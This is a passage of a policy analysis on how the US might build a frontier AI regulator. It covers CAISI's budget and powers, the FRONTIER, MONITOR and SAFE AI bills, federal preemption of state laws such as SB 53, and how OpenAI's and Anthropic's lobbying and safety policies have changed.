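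Bernard Madoff's fraud is a warning to supporters of both industry and government regulators. Madoff had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, which examined his brokerage without discovering the scheme. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving six substantive complaints about him over 16 years. Keeping industry off a government regulator's board does not ensure that the regulator will act on the complaints it receives.

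Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, one of the precedents Google cites, to inspect auditors after Enron. As a private nonprofit, it could set salaries well above the civil service scale, and for years it paid its board members more than $500,000 each. However, the SEC appoints the board, by law no more than two of its five members can be accountants, and none can work for an accounting firm while they serve. An AI regulator built this way could pay competitive salaries without giving developers any seats. Google doesn't explain why FARO needs industry directors when developers could advise it without voting.

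Google also hopes that other governments will automatically accept models that FARO has verified. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to treat an industry-funded American body as an authority on international standards. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Allies would probably also want to see the test results, which would be hard to arrange if developers submitted their audits to FARO in confidence, as Google proposes.

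### What CAISI has and what it would need

CAISI is small and has little legal protection. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it began as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order and is a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has no statute of its own, so an administration can change its mission without Congress, as the current one did in 2025 when it renamed the institute. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million in its 2024 spending law, enough to pay for 40 staff at a full cost of $250,000 each. Britain gave its equivalent an initial £100 million in 2023.

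The most detailed plan for enlarging CAISI is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would establish CAISI in law, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge fees and pay staff above the civil service scale.

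*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the draft would also move CAISI out of NIST, which doesn't regulate anyone, and make it a regulator with the power to license auditors, revoke their licences and set minimum requirements for audits. Companies may share less with an agency that can punish them, so CAISI would need a right to demand the access that developers now give voluntarily.

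Bullock sees this as a reason to start early. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, only the federal government will have the expertise and resources to regulate it, and an agency can't acquire these in a few months. He thinks it might be worth creating the legal structure even if the Commerce Department initially runs it badly. He has doubts about that too, because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

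The draft would make it harder to build expertise because, as the Cato Institute notes, all the CAISI provisions would expire after three years. Researchers would have to leave well-paid jobs for an agency that might close within a few years. Congress often uses expiry dates to force itself to review a law, but it could require a review after three years without abolishing the agency.

CAISI's work would also depend on secrets that other agencies hold. A tester checking whether a model helps with a nuclear weapon has to know which details would be useful to a weapon-builder, and the Energy Department keeps most of that information classified. Cyber tests would be better if intelligence agencies told CAISI which techniques foreign hackers were using. CAISI would need staff with clearances, computers that could run a frontier model alongside classified data, and written agreements with these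 agencies.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a regulator with early access to every frontier model would be a target for spies. They propose settling the rules for secrecy before the first classified finding. Anyone could read the ratings, the developer would receive detailed results, and officials would receive the classified details. Otherwise, they expect the government to classify more and more of the work.

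### Whether $100 million a year is enough

The table gives an invented staffing plan for an agency that oversees five developers. Its three testing teams are enough for the 20 evaluations a year assumed earlier, with each evaluation taking one team six weeks.

| Staff | Number | Salary each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three testing teams of ten | 30 | $400,000 | $12 million |
| Six examiners at each developer | 30 | $400,000 | $12 million |
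| Lawyers, investigators and rule-writers | 60 | $200,000 | $12 million |
| Computing, security and office staff | 40 | $150,000 | $6 million |
| All staff | 160 | | $42 million |

Benefits and offices might add 40% to salary costs, for a total of about $59 million. A $100 million budget would leave $41 million for computing and secure facilities, which seems adequate if developers have to provide free access to their models. So that budget is plausible for a regulator of this size, even with salaries that compete with the industry's.

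Established regulators have much more money. The FAA's safety office alone spends about $1.7 billion a year. The NRC had about $940 million and roughly 2,800 staff in 2024. But the NRC oversees 94 power reactors, along with many smaller users of nuclear material, so its budget comes to at most $10 million per reactor, while CAISI would have $20 million per developer.

This comparison is a bit too favorable to CAISI. The NRC applies methods that engineers have developed over decades, and reactor designs change slowly. CAISI would have to invent many of its tests and keep replacing them as models improved. It would also compete for experts with companies that spend far more. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in evaluation capacity, four times CAISI's proposed budget.

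GAAIA would authorise $100 million a year, but Congress would still have to pass a spending law each year to provide the money. The fees in the draft could be a more reliable source of income. A $100 million levy would cost five developers an average of $20 million each, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $25 billion.

### What an FAA for AI would have to certify

Amodei proposed the FAA as the best guide for regulating frontier models. Most people trust the FAA, mainly because of how it certifies aircraft, but the comparison doesn't include an equivalent method for AI.

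When a manufacturer designs a new airliner, it first agrees with the FAA on which requirements the design must meet. They then agree on how to demonstrate each one, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test. The manufacturer does this work, and the FAA or people it has authorised check the results. If the design passes, the FAA certifies it and can later order repairs to every aircraft of that type.

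The requirements for aircraft are specific. A wing must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. A full cabin of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely unlikely, and engineers aim for less than one in a billion flight hours.

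AI has no comparable list, and the probabilities would be hard to establish. Suppose a rule limited a model to giving useful help with a biological weapon in fewer than one in a million attempts to get it. If testers make *n* independent attempts and the model never helps, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need about three million such attempts to show that the model meets the limit.

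A computer could make that many attempts, but the result would apply only to attempts like the ones in the test, and attackers look for methods that the testers didn't try. Testing whether a wing can withstand weather is different because weather doesn't adapt to exploit the wing's weakest point. Nguyen and colleagues add that models change between measurements, so even a good result can quickly go out of date.

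This argument against an FAA for AI isn't decisive. The US government began certifying aircraft in 1927, through the Commerce Department, with much cruder methods than it uses now. It improved them partly by investigating crashes. An AI agency could also begin with imperfect tests, but it would need to learn as much as possible from near misses, because the worst AI accidents might be far deadlier than a plane crash.

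Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying developers' processes and monitoring them continuously for now, and saying openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This is realistic, but it doesn't solve the problem of thin safety plans. ARI would address that by holding every developer's framework to minimum federal standards. The agency could then add a few tests with fixed consequences. For example, a developer would have to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model that broke into a replica of a hospital network without human help. Congress would learn much more from a proposal with even three or four such tests than from a comparison with the FAA.

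### The three bills of December 2026

Members of Congress have specified a regulator more fully than the companies have, in three proposals. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released its draft text on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to their releases on Targeted News Service. The third is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which developed from GAAIA. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

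| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval required before release | Models must meet standards that the government sets, before internal or external use |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
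| Limits on the pace of development | Not a feature | Not a feature | CAISI can limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties, though its only Republican supporter is Celeste Maloy of Utah. The original version of FRONTIER had more Republican support. Obernolte and two other Republicans introduced it in July with Trahan and two other Democrats, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, but Trahan says they are still talking.

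#### FRONTIER

Since FRONTIER has no binding safety standards, a lot depends on what happens after an evaluator criticises a developer. Bullock found that under GAAIA, CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but a developer that did both might be free to ignore the auditor's advice. Trahan's office told him it might fix this gap in a later draft.

FRONTIER's power to block a model deals with the worst cases. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version already let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. But most problems will be too small to justify a ban. If an evaluator found that a developer's monitoring missed a tenth of attempted break-ins, the sensible response would be to order a fix within a month. Without a standard to enforce, the agency might have to either ban the model or do nothing.

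The draft GAAIA would let the Commerce Department use rulemaking to set minimum quality standards and update important definitions (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Bullock illustrates why this matters with xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but a federal agency with these powers could reject the document.

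#### MONITOR

MONITOR would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If CAISI were short of staff, a licensing law would hold back every model, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let models through untested. Under licensing, developers would therefore have a good reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget, but also a reason to lobby for easier tests, and the agency would be under pressure to approve models without examining them properly.

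#### SAFE AI

SAFE AI would require the most work from its regulator. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developers' own staff used them and again before public release. If this tripled the number of evaluations, from 20 to 60 a year, the agency in the staffing plan would need seven testing teams instead of three. Its staff costs would rise to about $81 million, leaving less than $20 million for computing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal's civil penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention a budget. Hashim and colleagues don't mention one either, although funding will largely determine whether any of these regulators can do its job.

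The bigger problem is that most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At a rate of 20 frontier models a year, developers would release 30 before the standards applied.

Some delay is reasonable, since the agency would have to hire people and write rules, and the cyber-incident law shows that even four years may not be enough. But some duties need less preparation than others. Developers could start reporting incidents and preserving records within a month, and companies that already have outside evaluators could give the agency those evaluators' reports immediately. The White House has moved faster, and its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

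If any of the three bills hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could then add a budget and an earlier start date.

### The minimum for a working regulator

A private body could do much of the testing, but it would need Congress to make membership compulsory and a government agency to back its decisions. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets two conditions for any private arrangement, which are that the government must approve the organisations doing the checking and must always be able to act if they fail. With those conditions, either a private body or an agency would need at least the following:

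- **A permanent legal basis.** Congress can review the regulator after three years, but the regulator shouldn't close automatically.
- **Guaranteed money.** A compulsory levy should cover the planned number of evaluations and rise when that number does.
- **Competitive pay.** Technical staff should earn enough to stay for several years, with a waiting period before they can join a company they have examined.
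- **A right of access.** The regulator must be able to test unreleased models, read internal records and interview staff, and a refusal should bring a daily fine.
- **Secure facilities.** Cleared staff, classified computers and agreements with the Energy Department and intelligence agencies should be in place before the first tests that need them.
- **A published method.** Developers should know what the regulator will test, what result counts as a failure and how much confidence the test deserves.
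- **Rules with a deadline.** Temporary rules should apply from the start and remain in force until the regulator replaces them.
- **A range of orders.** The regulator should be able to require a repair, impose a fine or suspend a model, and the developer should be able to appeal each decision to a court.

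## Deciding when federal law should replace state law

A regulator like that would take years to build, while California's SB 53 is already in force. Congress could override SB 53 with one sentence in a federal law, which would take effect when the president signed it unless it set a later date. If the federal tests, definitions and evaluators weren't ready until 2029, developers could spend two years with fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

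Khan objects to the sequencing in OpenAI's June blueprint, which would preempt state law before the federal rules are finished. She adds that preemption is among the hardest parts of a law to revisit. Developers already free of the state rules would also have little reason to help finish the federal ones.

### Floors, ceilings and whole fields

A federal floor sets a minimum, and states may demand more. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. A federal ceiling stops states from going beyond the federal rule. States can't add to the labels that federal law requires on meat, for example. Field preemption keeps states out of an entire subject, even where the federal government has no rule. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear power plants, although in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants on economic grounds.

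Suppose a federal law required developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, but didn't mention models that hack other companies. If the law was a floor, California could shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require reports of hacks too. If it was a ceiling on theft reports, California could still require reports of hacks, but couldn't shorten the deadline. If it preempted the whole field of incident reporting, California could do neither.

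### What has to come first in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism", because the states develop the rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. The blueprint presents the new duties as a list, but Khan points out that many of them depend on work nobody has done yet. The order would have to be roughly this:

1. Measurements: CAISI develops ways to measure dangerous capabilities, loss of control and recursive self-improvement.
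2. Thresholds: Congress or an agency decides which results count as a severe risk and which developers need outside assessment.
3. Certified assessors: CAISI sets standards for assessors, certifies them and helps pay to build up the industry.
4. Audits and evaluations: the assessors and CAISI check developers against the thresholds.

Transparency reports can start at once. Khan considers them the provision closest to ready because Congress could copy the format from SB 53, the EU's code of practice or the companies' own documents. Whistleblower protection can also start early, because Congress could model it on SB 53 or on the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank financial laws. Congress would only have to define which disclosures to protect.

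Some audits don't need to wait for all four steps either. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without knowing how to measure recursive self-improvement, though judging whether the plan is good enough requires the measurements and thresholds.

OpenAI's plan is ambiguous about when preemption would begin. OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean when the president signs the law or when CAISI completes its first evaluation, and those dates could be years apart. Congress could avoid much of the gap in regulation by copying SB 53's duties into the federal law and starting them immediately. The more lasting loss would then be the stronger laws that states might have passed while CAISI was working on its tests.

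### Comparing the preemption clauses

| Text | What states would lose | What states would keep | Kind of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, AI education | Field, with an undefined boundary |
| House draft, GAAIA (June) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, for three years | General laws and rules on what happens after deployment | Field |
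| FRONTIER Act (July) | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, state purchasing | Field, limited to three subjects |
| Anthropic's stated position | Some rules, such as those on disclosing tests and reporting incidents, in return for a very strong federal standard | An important role in AI policy and safety | Narrow, and only if the federal standard is strong |
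| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Much the same as under FRONTIER, plus the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety, whistleblower laws, court-made liability law | Field, plus a bar on suspensions |
| FRONTIER Act (revised by December) | No law stronger than the federal rules | Stronger state laws | Floor |

Khan warns that if Congress doesn't define "the same frontier safety risks", the courts will have to. For example, a state might require developers to test whether a chatbot helps teenagers make poisons. That could be a child-safety law, which OpenAI would leave to the states, or a frontier-safety law, which it would have federal law preempt.

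The June House draft had a similar problem. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in a Q&A that the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. Bullock, of LawAI, thought a court would probably read the draft more broadly. He cited a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did this.

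By the same reasoning, a state law about selling chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock also expected the draft to override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

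The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the clause, according to Capitol Releases. The result, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers only three subjects and explicitly protects state laws on children's safety. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption, which would begin on enactment, would be permanent.

The July clause also bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it took effect before the federal law. A court might agree, since judges usually give a law's text more weight than a sponsor's summary.

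The clause also protects more developers than the act regulates. Federal duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state rules covers anyone who builds an AI model. If thieves stole a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the act wouldn't require a report, and no state could pass a new law requiring one. The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would probably grow as training became more efficient.

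For the models it covers, the FRONTIER Act would improve on SB 53 in some ways. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and the deadline would be 72 hours instead of 15 days. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and sue for federal penalties, so the states would keep a role in enforcement.

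Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. By December the revised bill left stronger state laws in place. This removes most of the sequencing problem, because California could keep enforcing its own rules while the federal regulator got ready.

### Anthropic's precedents and its promise to redraft

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's Anthony Cimino as saying that preemption of AI safety laws should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Cimino cites federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents. Neither supports Anthropic's draft bill very well, because nuclear plants and high-risk devices need federal approval before use, while the draft would have displaced state laws without requiring federal approval of any model. Nuclear safety is also one of the clearest cases of field preemption, in which federal law displaces state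 law across a whole subject, so it is an odd precedent for narrow preemption.

The most contentious part of the draft was its bar on state legislatures and courts suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim also objects that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for model safety or for evaluators. With the states shut out as well, only Congress could strengthen the rules, which is why Nat Purser demands a federal system that can evolve. Congress has discussed frontier AI since 2023 without passing a law on it, and Hashim notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year.

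In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino says the promised redraft will make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". The first change would partly answer Purser. The second may not answer the critics of the suspension clause, because requiring a company to be able to shut down a model is different from having the power to order a shutdown. Mowshowitz thought the reply was better than a defence of the original text but still unacceptable, since the draft fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says should come with preemption.

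### The case for one national rule

In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued for uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. So far, differences between state laws are a weak argument for preempting those on frontier safety. Bullock describes the transparency rules in the New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical to California's. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

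Future laws could conflict more seriously. One state might require a developer to publish details of a test that another state wanted kept secret. Even compatible laws could waste scarce expertise. Suppose ten states each required a separate annual audit, and each audit took ten people earning $400,000 a year about six weeks. The salaries would cost a developer about $4.6 million a year, which is tiny for a company with $25 billion in revenue. But auditing five developers would keep nearly six teams busy all year, while one team could do a single national audit of each in about 30 weeks.

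National-security expertise is a stronger reason for a federal rule. States don't have the classified information needed for some weapons tests, and they have less experience running complicated regulatory programmes. Bullock notes that the Illinois law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. A federal regulator could have that power.

Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that winning the votes to preempt state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, but Obernolte still needed months to find a Democratic partner. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption. On the other side, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill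 to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

Cimino makes the same point about Congress, where some members are reluctant to pass an AI law that limits neither state nor federal regulation. Those members would get preemption in return for accepting federal duties. The revised FRONTIER Act offers them much less preemption, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined that version, though he may have reasons other than this change.

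### LawAI's argument for repairing the House bill

Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, but he wanted its critics to help fix it. Without a law, he argued, the executive branch would keep dealing with dangerous models case by case, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. The draft offered a federal system for audits and transparency that no state could match.

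He proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting only in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He worried mainly that broader preemption would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. Federal laws are much harder to pass than state laws, so a decent framework from 2026 could remain in place long after advances in AI had made it outdated.

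The July bill came much closer to this exchange, and Capitol Releases quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The sponsors' response to criticism supports his case for repair, but his argument has since weakened somewhat in another respect. When Democrats on a House AI commission said the June draft didn't meet the moment, he asked which bill did. By December there were stronger answers, though none had become law. The FRONTIER Act has gone no further than two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

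### Preemption that waits for the federal rules

Congress could settle the timing by making preemption conditional, so that state rules end only when working federal rules replace them. Two existing federal laws do something similar. The workplace-safety law lets states regulate any hazard that no federal standard covers. The chemicals law bars states from adopting certain new restrictions while the Environmental Protection Agency studies a chemical's risks, but it lifts the bar if the agency misses its deadline.

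For frontier AI, the text could have six clauses:

1. State rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting continue until the Commerce Secretary certifies that federal rules on the same subject are in force and working. Each subject has its own certificate, so slow progress on audits doesn't delay a national rule on incidents.
2. Each certificate depends on facts that outsiders can check. For incident reporting, Commerce needs a working channel and staff to read the reports. For audits, it needs at least three licensed evaluators and a completed report on every developer that must have one.
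3. Commerce publishes its evidence 30 days before the state rules stop, and any state can challenge the certificate in court. An administration that disliked state AI laws might otherwise certify a system that barely existed.
4. Federal rules displace state rules only for the developers and events they cover. States can still regulate a dangerous model that falls below the federal threshold.
5. While both sets of rules apply, a state accepts a federal report in place of its own if the two ask for the same information.
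6. A certificate lapses after three years unless Commerce renews it with fresh evidence, and lapses sooner if the regulator loses its funding or withdraws the rules. The state rules then revive without a new vote.

Companies would object that the last clause denies them permanent certainty. But a regulator that was doing its job could renew the certificate easily, and the review would force it to check whether its rules still suited current models. A harder problem is that a state office with nothing to do for three years would lose its staff. States could keep some of their expertise if state attorneys general received the federal reports and enforced the reporting requirements, as the July bill allows.

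The table applies the condition to the deadlines in the July bill. It assumes that the president signs the bill on 1 March 2027, that Commerce meets every deadline and licenses its first evaluator on 1 December 2027, and that courts accept the sponsors' view that the bill displaces existing state laws.

| Date | July bill as written | July bill with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | State rules on all three subjects stop. Developers must publish a federal transparency report with each new model | State rules continue. The federal transparency reports begin |
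| 28 August 2027 | The federal incident-reporting channel opens, and Commerce issues its rules for evaluators and safety frameworks | The same, and Commerce certifies incident reporting. State incident rules stop on 27 September |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have published safety frameworks and hired auditors to check compliance | The same, and Commerce certifies transparency. State transparency rules stop on 31 March |
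| 1 December 2028 | The largest developers must have hired a licensed evaluator | The same. State audit rules continue |
| 1 June 2029 | The first evaluators' reports are due at the latest | The same, and Commerce certifies audits. State audit rules stop on 1 July |

Under the bill as written, California couldn't fine a developer that stopped following its safety framework in June 2027, and the federal duty to follow a framework could still be nine months away. For nearly six months, developers would also have no general federal channel for reporting incidents, although they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

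Commerce might also run late, as CISA did with its cyber-incident rule. If the incident channel opened a year behind schedule, the gap under the bill as written would grow to almost 18 months. With the condition, state incident rules would stay in force for the extra year.

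## Comparing a proposal with the company's interests and record

OpenAI defends preemption as the way to get one national rule, while many of its critics suspect that it mainly wants weaker rules. The clause's wording won't settle whether they are right, but critics can learn more from how the company treated similar bills, whether it kept its own safety promises, and how much it would gain from the rule. These checks help predict what the company will do when legislators fill in the details, though they can't show whether a clause would work.

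### How the companies treated earlier bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, overlapped heavily with what OpenAI proposed two years later. Salvaggio points out that the bill would have required audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers, and created a public computing cluster much like the "Right to AI" in OpenAI's April paper.

In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear risks are national-security matters, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle. It warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that developers might leave California. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was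 slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies the job of enforcement. But OpenAI didn't explain what was wrong with the bill's requirements for audits and incident reports.

If OpenAI objected only to state regulation, it should have been willing to support the same duties in a federal bill. The letter lists three federal bills OpenAI backed, which would have supported the government's AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education. As OpenAI describes them, none would have required a developer to hire an auditor or report an incident. OpenAI could fairly answer that Congress wasn't close to passing anything stronger. Its June 2026 blueprint asks for both duties in federal law, which fits the explanation it gave in 2024.

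During the 2025 dispute over SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed two small groups that had criticised it, Encode and the Midas Project, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Encode had helped draft the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinnertime with a demand for documents about Musk that didn't exist. The Midas Project's founder said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring (Fortune, 2025).

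OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that this was intimidation and said the subpoenas were part of the Musk case, in which Encode had taken Musk's side. That would explain questions about Musk's money much better than questions about journalists. The Decoder also reports Calvin's claim that OpenAI asked Newsom to drop SB 53's requirements for any company working with the federal government on evaluations. If so, the request was consistent with OpenAI's preference for federal oversight, but it would also have exempted OpenAI, which was already working with CAISI.

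The actions of the political committee Leading the Future are harder to attribute to OpenAI. WYSU (2026) reports that the committee's main funders are Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in the Democratic congressional primary he lost on 23 June. Three weeks before the primary, OpenAI had proposed writing the shared core of RAISE and two similar laws into federal law.

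According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the committee's main goal is to elect candidates who support a federal AI policy instead of a fragmented, state-by-state approach. That goal doesn't easily explain keeping Bores in the state legislature and out of Congress, unless the donors expected him to write a stricter federal law than they wanted. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Fortune, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. The signal may have been weak, because Micah Lasher won without big AI money and pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

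Anthropic's record is closer to its proposals, though its support often came late and with conditions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then gave the amended bill tentative support |
| SB 53 (2025) | Opposed it, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 | Endorsed it shortly before it passed |
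| RAISE (2025) | Later proposed putting its core into federal law and preempting the state version | A co-founder worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies; after it became law, Anthropic praised it |
| Bores's campaign (2026) | Its president helped fund the committee opposing him | Backed one of the committees that together spent $19 million supporting him |

Anthropic's October draft bill made it hard for the government to act before a disaster, as the company's early request on SB 1047 would have. Anthropic seems to have held this view fairly steadily for two years. Critics who saw the draft as a sudden betrayal were probably relying more on Amodei's essays than on the company's lobbying.

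### How their own safety policies changed

Each company has a written policy on when it will hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund quote the full passage in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. The promise does not cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which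 several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this is not a commitment to do so.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the research organisation GovAI, explain that it had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the 2024 version also let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them if rivals are careful, though it kept the safeguards it already had in place.

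Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as abandoning many previous commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They add that if the problem is competition between companies, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

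The company went further in June, when it proposed letting the government block releases. Its record makes that proposal more believable, because it had dropped a burdensome promise for fear of careless rivals and so has an obvious reason to want a law that binds them too. The same record makes the October draft harder to defend, since the draft would have made that law difficult to use.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Testers would determine that score by re-evaluating the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no such score. A model with "High" capabilities now can't be deployed "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The company's leaders decide whether that has happened, with advice from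 an internal group.

Both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, so the change is smaller than it looks. But outsiders could check a score against the earlier version's published scale, while the 2025 version gives them no standard for judging "sufficiently". It also dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release, judge that relaxing wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Critics including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute objected to this clause (Fortune, 2025), though its conditions are quite strict on paper.

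The framework had its hardest test in the summer of 2026. The 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model with "Critical" capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out such capabilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI then partly halted development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. That day, its *Path to Astra* (2026) also declared the safeguards good enough for release, and Astra then went on sale.

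It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI can say that it had set new security requirements before it confirmed the rating, and that the delays were expensive. A critic can say that OpenAI wrote the missing standard while some of the work it was supposed to halt continued. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI judged its own compliance, which is a good argument for an outside regulator.

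Vague wording makes these disputes hard to settle. Fortune (2026) reports that in the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no definitive test for the autonomy that would have triggered the safeguards. A numerical promise is easier to check. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, but Salvaggio writes that the team got 1–2%, on ageing hardware.

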